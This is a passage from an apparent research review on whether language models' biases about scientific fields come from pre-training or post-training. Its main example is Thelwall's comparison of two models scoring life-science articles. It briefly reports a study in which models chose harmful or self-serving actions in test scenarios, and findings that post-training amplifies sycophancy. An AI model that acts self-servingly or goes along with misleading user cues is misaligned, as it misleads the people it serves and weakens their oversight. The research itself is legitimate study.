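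Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, measured whether a model's leanings follow associations of this kind. They studied social stereotypes. Their materials were pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". For each pair, they calculated how strongly a sample of the model's own pre-training corpus linked the group with each word, using pointwise mutual information:

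PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))].

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of two words is zero when they appear together exactly as often as expected by chance. Suppose "sociology" appears in 1% of passages and "rigorous" in 2%. By chance, both words would appear in 0.02% of passages. If they appear together in only 0.01%, their PMI is log 0.5, or about −0.69. If "virology" is as common as "sociology" but appears with "rigorous" in 0.04% of passages, its PMI with "rigorous" is about +0.69.

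Yahia and colleagues studied OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, two small models whose developers released their training text and many intermediate versions. They found that the models tended to prefer the stereotyped sentence more strongly when the training text favoured it more strongly. This correlation was absent before training and consistently positive from the 2,000th training step. In OLMo 2 1B, stereotyped preferences grew fastest in the first 6.8% of pre-training, while the model was still acquiring basic language skills, and changed little in later stages.

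If models learn the reputations of fields in the same way, a field's name should affect the model's judgement even when the research is the same. An evaluator could test this by taking an abstract that could come from either of two disciplines, changing only the name of the department or journal, and comparing the scores. Uneven coverage and familiar wording would cause almost no difference between the scores, since nearly all the text stays the same.

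### Missing negative results

Scientists publish positive findings more readily than negative ones and leave many failed studies unpublished. A corpus of published papers therefore makes it seem that most things researchers look for exist. A model trained on that corpus might underrate a proposal that expects no effect, or a paper that reports none.

Bao and colleagues looked for this tendency in the hypotheses that models proposed. They counted substantive null hypotheses, which predict that an effect, relationship or difference is absent. An example from one social science preprint is that changing what people see on social media for six months would not alter their dislike of the opposing party. Human authors proposed a null hypothesis in 0.8% of papers, and every model proposed them much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors had proposed one, no model did. The gap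 also appeared with 10,000 journal articles from 2026 that had no preprint version and were very unlikely to be in any model's training data. About 1.0% of the human hypotheses for these articles were null, compared with at most 0.35% of any model's.

Bao and colleagues compared three base models with their tuned versions to see whether post-training was responsible. The tuned version of Qwen3-4B proposed 71.1% fewer null hypotheses than its base model, and the tuned version of Ministral-3B proposed 91.0% fewer. But the tuned version of OLMo-3-7B proposed 3% more than its base model.

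Bao and colleagues find no consistent pattern, which is a fair conclusion from three small models. But the two large drops suggest that post-training can suppress null hypotheses on its own, perhaps because human raters prefer agreeable answers. The file drawer effect remains a plausible cause, though this comparison does not establish it.

Publication bias would also need to differ between fields to produce a topic disparity. Bao and colleagues estimate that 74% of medical abstracts and 77% of social science abstracts from 2010 to 2025 contain no null statement. This three-point difference is unlikely to produce much disparity between the two fields. The effect should be larger for types of research that often set out to show an absence, such as replication studies or chemical safety tests.

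### Why post-training can leave a leaning in place

Developers might hope that post-training would remove whatever the corpus put in. The mathematics of the usual method shows why it need not. During reinforcement learning, developers normally add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, to keep the assistant from producing nonsense that happens to earn a high reward. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the exact solution to this trade-off between reward and penalty:

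*P*<sub>tuned</sub>(*y*|*x*) = *P*<sub>base</sub>(*y*|*x*) × exp(*β* × *r*(*x*, *y*)) / *Z*<sub>*x*</sub>.

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is an answer and *r* is its reward. *β* sets how much the reward counts compared with staying close to the starting model, and *Z*<sub>*x*</sub> scales the probabilities to add up to 1. The tuned model's probability of giving an answer is therefore proportional to the starting model's probability times exp(*β* × *r*).

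Suppose a student asks which of two fields to enter, and the base model favours virology over nursing research by 4 to 1. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for the other removes *Z*<sub>*x*</sub> and leaves

tuned odds = 4 × exp(*β* × (*r*<sub>virology</sub> − *r*<sub>nursing</sub>)).

If both answers earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1. To make them even, the answer that recommends nursing research must earn a reward that is higher by ln 4/*β*, or about 1.39/*β*. With *β* = 1, the results are as follows:

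| Extra reward for recommending nursing research | Tuned odds for virology | Probability of virology |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 6.6 to 1 | 87% |
| 0 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 2.4 to 1 | 71% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 1.39 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.54 to 1 | 35% |

A reward of 1 in favour of nursing research is substantial, because under the formula for predicting human choices, people would prefer that answer about 73% of the time. Yet the tuned model would still recommend virology more often. In practice the two rewards may be nearly equal, because people who compare answers for helpfulness and tone have little reason to prefer one field to the other. Post-training can then make the assistant politer and clearer without changing its choice between the fields.

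The formula describes an ideal result that real training only approximates. Its "base" is the model that reinforcement learning starts from, which has usually already learned from example answers. Those examples could have weakened the leaning or created it.

### Rewards with an inherited leaning

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so the reward may not be the independent correction described in the example. Christian and colleagues asked whether a reward model inherits preferences from the language model it is built from. If it does, the reward may increase a leaning it was supposed to correct, as in the first row of the table.

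Researchers examined ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked each model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the reward it gave every token in its vocabulary as an answer. The question had 54 versions, half of them about the worst thing. They then compared how the models ranked two groups of words that psychologists use. Agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships.

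For the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The difference was medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). Among their ten highest-scoring answers, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

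The developers of these reward models had used various data and methods, so Christian and colleagues looked for the difference at an earlier stage of training. They measured the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 of the words. The same split appeared in both the instruction-tuned versions and those that had only been pre-trained.

They then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 pairs of answers in which people had marked the better one, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models narrowed early in training, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. In runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset, more data shrank the gap, which had mostly disappeared at around 100,000 pairs.

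That threshold does not hold generally. When Christian and colleagues added a third starting model, Qwen, its gap with both Llama and Gemma remained after 100,000 pairs. Another team's reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, but their method was designed to preserve features of the original language model and may have preserved the leaning too.

The retraining experiment is strong evidence that the starting model matters, since nothing else differed. It is weaker evidence about pre-training, because Meta and Google had already instruction-tuned the starting models in their own ways. The case for pre-training depends on finding the same split in the pre-trained versions.

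### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the two stages more directly. They trained two pre-trained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of instructions and answers, Tulu-2 and Flan. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, which produced twelve tuned models. Models tuned on the same dataset should have similar biases if the instruction data determined those biases, whereas models tuned from the same pre-trained model should have similar biases if pre-training did.

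The researchers tested models for 32 cognitive biases, or systematic departures from rational choice. To test for anchoring, for instance, they asked a model what percentage of a budget to allocate, either directly or after asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The difference between the answers gave a score between −1 and 1. Each tuned model had a profile of 32 scores, one for each bias.

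The profiles grouped more clearly by pre-trained model than by instruction dataset. On a common measure of how well groups hold together, which runs from −1 to 1, grouping by pre-trained model scored 0.104, grouping by dataset 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had tuned.

A score of 0.104 is low in absolute terms, so the groups were loose and much of the variation had other causes. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture as well as training text, so the experiment can't show which of these differences mattered. To save computing power, the researchers used a method that updates only a small set of added parameters, which might leave more of the original model intact than full training would.

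Pre-training can affect the direction of a bias that is barely visible before instruction training. On a test of whether believable conclusions sway a model's judgement of logically valid arguments, the pre-trained models both scored close to zero, with 0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5. After their developers' own instruction training, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction datasets, most OLMo models still had negative scores and most T5 models still had positive ones.

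Christian and colleagues studied words about values, and Itzhak and colleagues studied errors in reasoning, so neither experiment tested judgements about scientific fields. Their results make it credible that a leaning towards a field could survive post-training, but don't show whether any particular leaning did.

### Leanings that begin in post-training

Other experiments have traced biases to the training that follows pre-training. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven base models with their tuned versions by having them choose which country had acted more justifiably in a dispute, such as one in which a military aircraft strays into foreign airspace and is shot down. They swapped the countries' roles and the order of the names so that a consistent preference for one country would stand out.

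Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, showed the clearest change after post-training. Its log-odds in favour of China rose from −0.15, not significantly different from zero, to 2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model in the direction associated with its developer's country or region, although a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight.

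Sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's suggestions, also seems to depend heavily on post-training. According to *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), base models almost never changed their answers to follow a misleading cue. They already had the internal pattern linked to doing so, but post-training amplified it three- to fivefold and made it affect behaviour.

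*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), which assesses models as substitutes for human annotators, likewise reports lower average bias in base models than in tuned models of similar size. The tuned models' answers varied much less from run to run, which makes small preferences easier to detect, so a bias from pre-training could look as if tuning had introduced it. The comparison did not vary pre-training and tuning independently, so it is only weak evidence.

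These findings are compatible with the inheritance experiments because the two sets of results concern different biases. Developers and raters have obvious reasons to reward agreeable answers, and may well have views on international politics. They have less reason to care whether an answer favours virology or nursing research, so a bias about fields is somewhat more likely to be inherited from pre-training. Artificial intelligence may be an exception, since the people who build the models work in it.

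### What would prove a pre-training origin

To attribute a field bias to pre-training, an evaluator needs to know what text the model was trained on. If it was trained on an open corpus such as Dolma, the evaluator could count how often words of praise and doubt occur near the names of many fields, then predict from those counts which fields the model will favour before collecting its judgements. Yahia and colleagues controlled for word frequency and sentence length in their version of this test, and a test on fields would need similar controls.

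Even if the opinions of a field in the training corpus predict the model's verdicts well, those opinions may not have caused the verdicts. Writers may praise virology because virologists do good work, and the model may score virology papers highly because it recognises good work. Comparing the verdicts with expert scores would help, but experts read many of the same opinions, which may influence their scores too.

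Evaluators next need to test the base model, because if the leaning is already there, later training cannot have introduced it. Base models don't reliably answer questions, so evaluators usually compare the probabilities of two possible continuations, such as "strong" and "weak" after the same abstract. This method can fail when both continuations are improbable. In Bladon and Bent's study, the base version of Mistral gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 0.04%, so comparing them reveals little about which one it prefers.

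A neutral result from a base model does not rule out a pre-training origin either, as the experiment with OLMo and T5 showed. A positive result also leaves the origin uncertain, because some base models were trained on data that post-trained models wrote or filtered. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* notes that Qwen's developers used earlier assistants to filter the pre-training data for Qwen2.5 and to write some of it, so a leaning in that base model could have begun in an older model's post-training. When the verdict is a refusal to help, a filter elsewhere on the access path could also be the cause.

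The most convincing test is to change the corpus and train again. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* to test whether writing about AI affects how models behave. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, changing only the material about AI, then gave them scenarios with a choice between an acceptable action and a harmful or self-serving one. The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI reduced this to 31%. Adding invented documents in which AI systems behave well, equal to about 1% of the training text, reduced it to 9%.

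All four models then went through identical post-training. With an added instruction to behave well, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the favourable documents. Because the researchers controlled the text itself, this result provides a kind of evidence that the inheritance experiments lack.

The unfavourable documents had a less consistent effect. Before post-training, stories of AI systems behaving badly raised the rate from 45% to 51%, but had no effect on questions that the invented documents did not cover. After post-training, the model trained on these stories behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Training on text that disparages a field might therefore produce a model that rates the field lower, or one that later training corrects unusually easily.

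An equivalent experiment on fields would add documents that praise or disparage one discipline without changing the facts about its research, apply the same post-training to each model, and have all the models score the same papers. The documents would need to cover some of the discipline's topics and omit others, to show whether the attitude spreads to the topics left out. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip. They got most of the benefit by adding favourable documents only in the last tenth of the base model's training, so an experiment on fields could use less computing by starting from an existing model.

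One training run per condition would not be enough. When Yahia and colleagues compared ten models that differed only in their random seed, overall stereotype scores on one benchmark varied by 3.94 percentage points, but scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44. A difference of that size between two fields could come from the seed alone. Removing a suspect source can also have mixed effects. Compared with a model trained on the full corpus, their model trained without Reddit text had gender scores closer to neutral on both benchmarks, but its race scores moved in opposite directions on the two.

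Outside evaluators can't apply these tests to most commercial models, because the companies release neither the base model nor the corpus. But evaluators can still check whether a preference persists when the question is reworded. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) put 4,442 questions to several models, each asking for an arbitrary choice, such as a random popular butterfly. They asked each question 30 times directly and then in 30 everyday scenarios, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They called a bias deep if the model strongly favoured one answer and usually gave it in the scenarios too, and shallow if the preference depended on the original wording.

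In OLMo-3-7B, the share of questions with a deep bias rose from 9.8% after pre-training to 12.6% at the end of post-training, while the share with a shallow bias rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. A preference for a field that disappears when the evaluator rephrases the question is therefore more likely to come from post-training, and one that survives is more likely to be inherited. Some surviving preferences may still not be inherited, since even among the deepest biases after instruction training, only 62.3% matched the answer that the pre-trained model favoured.

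## Comparing scores across topics, models and inputs

Most evaluators have neither a model's training text nor expert scores for the articles it judges. Thelwall's study of 73,489 articles shows how much they can learn from models' scores alone by comparing them across topics, across models, and between abstracts and full texts.

### The articles and the models

All the articles came from MDPI, a Swiss publisher with many large journals. Thelwall randomly sampled 5,000 articles published from 2020 to 2023 from each of its 15 largest life science journals, except *Medicina*, which had only 3,489. Using one publisher avoided differences between publishers, and stopping at 2023 excluded most articles that authors might have written with a language model.

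The two judges were OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemma 3 27B, which anyone can download and run. Each scored every article five times from its title and abstract and five times from its full text, producing nearly 1.5 million scores. Both are mid-sized models, well behind the strongest of late 2026, and stronger models may have different biases. They are still reasonable choices for the task. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (Thelwall and Mohammadi, 2025) found that several mid-sized models, including Gemma 3 27B, ranked 2,780 medical and life science articles about as well as two commercial models, ChatGPT 4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

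### Testing one word at a time

Thelwall split the articles at the median score and compared the shares of higher-scoring and lower-scoring articles that contained each word. When GPT-OSS-120B scored the articles from their abstracts, "virus" appeared in 8.7% of the higher-scoring articles and 3.2% of the lower-scoring ones.

A chi-squared test compares such counts with those expected if the word had nothing to do with the score. If the halves are equal, each has about 36,745 articles, and "virus" appears in about 3,197 of the higher half and 1,176 of the lower. With no association, each half would have 2,186. The test squares the gap between the observed count *O* and the expected count *E*, divides by *E*, and adds up the results for articles with and without the word in each half:

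χ² = Σ (*O* − *E*)² / *E* = 467 + 467 + 29.5 + 29.5 = 993.

Thelwall reports a chi-squared value of 973. The figures differ because the halves were not quite equal. The word appeared in 4,464 articles, or 6.07% of the total. This is above the midpoint of 8.7% and 3.2%, so the higher-scoring group must have been slightly larger. Adjusting for this gives about 972. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time.

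Testing thousands of words also produces false positives. If 10,000 words had no connection to the score, about 500 would still have *p*-values below 0.05. To limit these, Thelwall used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the *m* results from the smallest *p*-value to the largest and finds the last one, in position *k*, whose *p*-value is no more than 0.05 × *k*/*m*. The procedure counts that result and all those before it as significant.

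The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those accepted. Thelwall describes it as protecting the family-wise error rate, the chance of even one false finding, which would be a stronger guarantee. When Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, tested whether 146 topics at ICLR, the machine-learning conference, had unusual acceptance rates, they found 49 significant topics with Benjamini–Hochberg but only 19 with a family-wise correction. The choice hardly matters for the leading words in Thelwall's lists, since even the thirtieth word for high scores had a chi-squared of 338.

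The test also treats every article as independent, although one research team may write several on the same subject. Even if the articles carried only as much information as a tenth of that number of independent articles, the value for "virus" would still be about 97.

### Why significance is not size

Chi-squared grows in proportion to the number of articles. The same percentages for "virus" in 735 articles would give a value of about 10, although the word's association with the score would be no weaker. A better guide to the strength of the association is the share of articles containing the word that scored above the median, which would be 50% if the word made no difference. These figures assume equal halves:

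| Word | Higher-scoring articles | Lower-scoring articles | Chi-squared | Articles with the word that scored above the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| we | 55.5% | 39.1% | 1,972.6 | 59% |
| virus | 8.7% | 3.2% | 973.0 | 73% |
| viruses | 4.0% | 0.9% | 712.5 | 82% |
| questionnaire | 1.8% | 5.3% | 662.4 | 25% |
| patients | 24.1% | 30.7% | 391.9 | 44% |
| students | 0.4% | 1.8% | 371.1 | 18% |

"Patients" and "students" have almost the same chi-squared, but an article about students was much more likely to score below the median than one about patients. "Patients" has a similar chi-squared because it appears in about 26 times as many articles.

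Even these shares do not show how many points a topic gains or loses, because the test treats an article just above the median the same as one far above it. Thelwall estimated the size of the differences by grouping articles with similar wording into 25 clusters and comparing the clusters' average scores. The study also lists the phrases whose articles had the highest and lowest average scores. "Cryo-EM", a method of imaging molecules, is at the top, and "dental students" is near the bottom. These extremes probably exaggerate the differences between topics, because they come from a very large number of phrases, some of which appear in only 25 articles.

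### What the models favoured

GPT-OSS-120B tended to give high scores to work on viruses, genes, genomes, cells, proteins and mice, and low scores to work involving questionnaires, patients, hospitals and students. Gemma 3 27B's scores followed largely the same pattern.

GPT-OSS-120B's scores seem to follow the scale of the research, with molecular studies at the top and studies of whole people at the bottom. "Viruses" is a misleading name for the research it scored highly, because clusters of articles about COVID-19 were among the lowest-scoring. Many of those articles presumably dealt with patients or public health rather than the virus itself.

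The strongest signals were stylistic. "We" and "here" were the top words for high scores, while "objectives" and "materials", which are headings in structured abstracts, were the top words for low ones. "Was" and "were" also went with low scores, as Thelwall and colleagues had found with human assessors in several sciences. According to *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026), models seem to rank articles better from abstracts than from full texts, so they may rely on features unrelated to quality.

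Articles that mentioned Romania or Saudi Arabia also tended to score low, and the city of Iași was near the bottom of the phrase list. The test cannot separate a country from the research its authors send to these journals, so the low scores could reflect a bias against Romania, a bias against small hospital studies, or weaker articles.

### Looking inside each journal

Some of the disparity could come from the journals. If *Viruses* is more selective than *Healthcare*, which publishes many surveys, virus studies would score higher for a good reason. Thelwall therefore repeated the word test inside each journal, using GPT-OSS-120B's scores. These are the numbers of journals, out of 15, in which selected words had a significant association:

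| Word | Higher scores | Lower scores |
|---|---|---|
| we | 11 | 0 |
| genes | 4 | 0 |
| mice | 4 | 0 |
| viruses | 2 | 0 |
| virus | 1 | 0 |
| cells | 2 | 2 |
| patients | 0 | 6 |
| hospital | 0 | 5 |
| students | 0 | 3 |
| questionnaire | 0 | 2 |

The low scores for patients and hospitals were fairly consistent across journals. The preference for viruses was much less consistent, and "cells" had no consistent direction. This is partly because the test is weak. Each journal has about a fifteenth of the articles. Most journals have few articles about viruses, and almost all the articles in *Viruses* are about them, so there is little to compare within a journal.

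In one journal, the words "interviews", "qualitative" and "themes" were each associated with higher model scores, even though British assessors had tended to mark such research down. A model's low scores for questionnaires therefore do not necessarily show a general bias against social research.

Comparing articles within a journal removes differences in average selectivity between journals, but it assumes that a journal's articles on different topics are equally good. A journal might receive better mouse studies than questionnaire studies and publish both. The within-journal results are therefore stronger evidence of a topic disparity than the pooled results, but they do not establish a field bias.

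### Subtracting one model from another

A second model offers a way round the missing quality scores. Let *q*(*t*) be the average quality of the articles on topic *t*, and *b*(*m*, *t*) the bias of model *m* on that topic. The model's average score is then

*s*(*m*, *t*) = *q*(*t*) + *b*(*m*, *t*).

Because both models score the same articles, subtracting one from the other removes the quality:

*s*(GPT, *t*) − *s*(Gemma, *t*) = *b*(GPT, *t*) − *b*(Gemma, *t*).

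If the left-hand side is not zero, at least one of the two biases is not zero. However, the difference may arise only because one model scores more strictly. Gemma 3 27B scored abstracts 0.234 points higher on average, 2.690 against 2.456. Such gaps are common, and can be large even between models that rank work about equally well. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark 977 Brazilian practice essays from 0 to 1,000. The models' average marks spanned 219 points, although their correlations with human marks all lay in a narrow band.

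A topic preference would make the gap between the two models' scores vary by topic. Thelwall calculated this gap for each article, split the articles at the median gap, and ran the word test again. "Virus" appeared in 7.6% of the articles that GPT-OSS-120B scored relatively high and 4.6% of the others. "Learning" appeared in 4.2% of the articles that Gemma 3 27B scored relatively high and 2.0% of the others. "Accuracy", "images" and "training", which suggest machine learning, were also more common in the articles that Gemma scored relatively high, as was "randomized", which suggests clinical trials.

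Thelwall suggests several causes. GPT-OSS-120B was trained on newer data, in which language models may have displaced traditional machine learning, while Google may have had more technical documents to train on. Either could produce a familiarity effect. The developers' feedback training may also have taught the models to weight rigour differently. GPT-OSS-120B also gave relatively higher scores to articles that mentioned China, perhaps for political reasons. The study did not test any of these explanations.

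### Biases that both models share

Subtraction also removes any bias the models have in common. Model *m*'s bias on topic *t* is the sum of a shared part, *c*(*t*), and a part of its own, *d*(*m*, *t*). The shared part cancels, leaving *d*(GPT, *t*) − *d*(Gemma, *t*). If virus studies deserve 2.5 and the models give them 2.9 and 2.8, the difference is only 0.1, although both models overrate the topic by at least 0.3.

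Overlapping pre-training corpora are likely to produce this kind of bias, so comparing the two models is least informative where an inherited bias is most likely. A shared bias could explain some of the similarity between the models' preferences, and the strong correlation between their average scores for the 15 journals.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

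Thelwall, citing Kim and colleagues, cautions that larger models seem to differ less from one another, so evidence of bias might be weaker or absent in them. The evidence from subtraction might well disappear, but the bias could remain, since larger models may be more alike partly because they share more errors.

Because models' errors are correlated, adding judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine models. By a standard formula, *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation *r* are equivalent to *k*/[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*] independent votes. For these nine models, that is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2.

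Evaluators can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both statements, they must share an error. If both accept only the false one, an evaluator who doesn't know the answer can't tell that they are wrong. This method would probably miss a shared preference for virus studies, because both models would rate the virus study higher however the evaluator phrased the question.

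### Must at least one model be biased?

Thelwall concludes that the differences prove that at least one of the two models is biased. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. The articles on each topic have a single correct average score.
2. Both models are estimating that score, on the same scale.
3. A model without topic bias departs from the correct score by the same amount on every topic.
4. The gap between the two models' scores changes systematically from topic to topic.
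5. Therefore, at least one model departs from the correct score by different amounts on different topics.

The conclusion follows from the premises, because if both departures were constant, the gap between them would be too. Only the first two premises are open to doubt.

The first fails if equally qualified panels would give a topic different averages. If the reasonable range for machine-learning studies runs from 2.4 to 2.7, one model could average 2.45 and the other 2.65 without either being wrong. Human scores do not seem to mean the same thing in every topic either. Xu and colleagues looked at ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 with an average reviewer score close to 5. The conference accepted 52.6% of these papers in the five topics with the highest acceptance rates and 6.6% in the five with the lowest, though the typical difference between topics was much smaller. Anyone using reviewers'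 scores as the correct answer would still first have to establish that a 5 means the same in every topic.

Thelwall can reply by defining the correct score as the average from a particular large group of experts. That makes the premise defensible, but the conclusion then holds only relative to that group.

The second premise fails if the models weigh the criteria differently. Thelwall's prompt asked for scores for rigour, originality and significance but gave no formula for combining them. Suppose that two models agree completely on these scores for a clinical trial and a virus study. Both give significance a weight of 30%, but model A gives originality 50% and rigour 20%, while model B does the reverse:

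| Study | Rigour | Originality | Significance | Model A overall | Model B overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial | 3.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.68 | 2.92 |
| Virus study | 2.6 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.90 | 2.72 |

Model A rates the virus study higher and model B rates the trial higher, as GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 3 27B respectively tended to, although neither A nor B favours any topic. At least one of them still uses different weights from the experts, so it is biased by Thelwall's definition. But specifying the weights would correct this bias, and that is much easier than removing a prejudice.

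Comparing the models' scores for each criterion would test this explanation. Ideally, an evaluator would ask for each score separately, because Sunkavalli found that marks given in a single answer tend to reflect an overall impression, and that asking separately halved this effect. The order of the questions could matter too. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine models rate the hatefulness of online comments and found that reversing the order of ten questions nearly halved the odds that GPT-OSS-120B would choose the next higher category.

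The models may also use the scale differently. GPT-OSS-120B's journal averages for abstracts run from 2.209 to 2.689, a range of 0.480, while Gemma 3 27B's run from 2.457 to 2.839, a range of 0.382. If one model spreads its scores more widely, comparing the models by subtraction will make it appear biased towards every high-scoring topic and against every low-scoring one.

The journal averages allow a rough check. GPT-OSS-120B's have a standard deviation about 25% larger, so stretching Gemma 3 27B's averages by that amount around their mean gives both models the same spread. The last two columns show how much higher GPT-OSS-120B scored each journal, relative to its usual gap with Gemma 3 27B:

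| Journal | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemma 3 27B | Relative difference | After matching the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Viruses* | 2.689 | 2.839 | +0.08 | +0.05 |
| *Cancers* | 2.590 | 2.803 | +0.02 | −0.01 |
| *Healthcare* | 2.255 | 2.526 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| *Diagnostics* | 2.376 | 2.665 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| *Nutrients* | 2.426 | 2.707 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Nearly half of GPT-OSS-120B's apparent preference for *Viruses* disappears, as does all of its apparent preference against *Healthcare*. The differences for *Diagnostics* and *Nutrients* remain. Journals are only a rough substitute for topics, but the result suggests the raw differences overstate the preference for virus research.

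GPT-OSS-120B's wider spread of scores cannot explain all the differences between the two models, because a wider spread alone would not change the order of the averages. GPT-OSS-120B gave *Agronomy* a higher average than *Nutrients*, while Gemma 3 27B did the opposite. In the word lists, articles that mention "prevalence" tended to get low scores from Gemma 3 27B. A wider spread would have pushed their GPT-OSS-120B scores even lower, but GPT-OSS-120B scored them relatively high.

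Sachdeva and Boudol use a method that separates these effects more formally. It models the log-odds of a rater choosing category *k* rather than the one below as

log(*p*<sub>*k*</sub>/*p*<sub>*k*−1</sub>) = *θ* − *δ* − *α* − *τ*<sub>*k*</sub> − *β*.

In a version for research, *θ* would be the article's quality, *δ* the difficulty of the criterion, *α* the model's strictness, *τ*<sub>*k*</sub> the threshold for the category, and *β* the model's extra strictness towards a field. The thresholds would have to vary between models to capture differences in spread. Sachdeva and Boudol took the values of *θ* from human ratings. If an evaluator estimated *θ* from the models' own scores instead, a bias common to all the models would be mistaken for quality. Subtracting scores also hides such a bias, because it cancels out.

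Therefore, whichever single panel of experts the models are compared with, at least one of them very probably treats some topics differently from others. However, part of the difference over viruses seems to come from how the models use the scale.

### Abstracts and full texts

The same reasoning applies when one model is given two kinds of input. Using full texts instead of abstracts raised the average score from 2.456 to 2.605 for GPT-OSS-120B and from 2.690 to 2.944 for Gemma 3 27B, but some topics gained more than others. With Gemma 3 27B, articles on soil and crops gained a lot, while articles on patients gained little. The model scored *Agronomy* below *Biomedicines* on abstracts (2.668 against 2.730) but above it on full texts (2.993 against 2.951). With GPT-OSS-120B, articles on food quality gained more than articles on machine learning.

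An abstract contains less information than the full article, so a judge may reasonably score an article differently after reading all of it. Over a whole topic, these changes should cancel out. If soil studies deserve 2.8 on average, a well-calibrated judge will average 2.8 with either input, because its overestimates from abstracts will balance its underestimates. If the average change differs between topics, at least one input must be producing a topic bias, provided the correct score is the same for both inputs.

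Giving a model the full text of an article does not seem to make its scores more accurate. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) compared model scores with a department's own ratings of 58 information science articles. Full texts tended to raise ChatGPT's scores without bringing them closer to the human ranking, perhaps because authors present their work favourably throughout. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) suggests that abstracts already contain the main claims and that further details may distract current models.

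Thelwall considers two explanations for why complex research gains from full texts, but neither fits machine learning, which is complex and gained little. Thelwall rejects the first, that an abstract cannot do complex research justice, for this reason. The second is that models cannot follow complex methods and treat a long description of them as a sign of quality, but this also predicts a large gain for machine learning.

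From these comparisons, Thelwall concludes that one model is biased with both inputs and the other with at least one. This would follow if all four sets of scores differed from one another, since at most one set could then be correct. But the word tests covered only three of the six possible pairs: the two models on abstracts, and the two inputs for each model. On that evidence alone, both models could be unbiased with full texts and biased with abstracts. The journal averages make this unlikely, because on full texts GPT-OSS-120B scored *Agronomy* below *Biomedicines*, while Gemma 3 27B scored it above. The sets of scores in the other two untested pairs also rank some journals differently, so Thelwall's conclusion is probably right, although the reported tests do not establish it.

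## Comparing model judgements with those of experts

Comparing models with experts can expose biases that the models share, which comparing the models with each other would miss. However, expert scores are scarce. According to *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, earlier studies of published articles used scores from the research team or a proxy, such as the average score of the authors' department. Experts also have their own leanings. Scientists surveyed by Bao and colleagues rated research ideas that resembled their own work as more feasible and more likely to be true, but less novel.

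### Allowing for disagreement between reviewers

*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) uses individual reviewers' scores for 2,267 applications to two British funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and the Economic and Social Research Council. The applications came from four calls in 2023 that were open to any topic. Gemma 3 27B performed best of the six models tested. It was given each project's vision and approach but not the sections on the team, ethics or costs. The researchers averaged its scores for each application across ten differently worded prompts.

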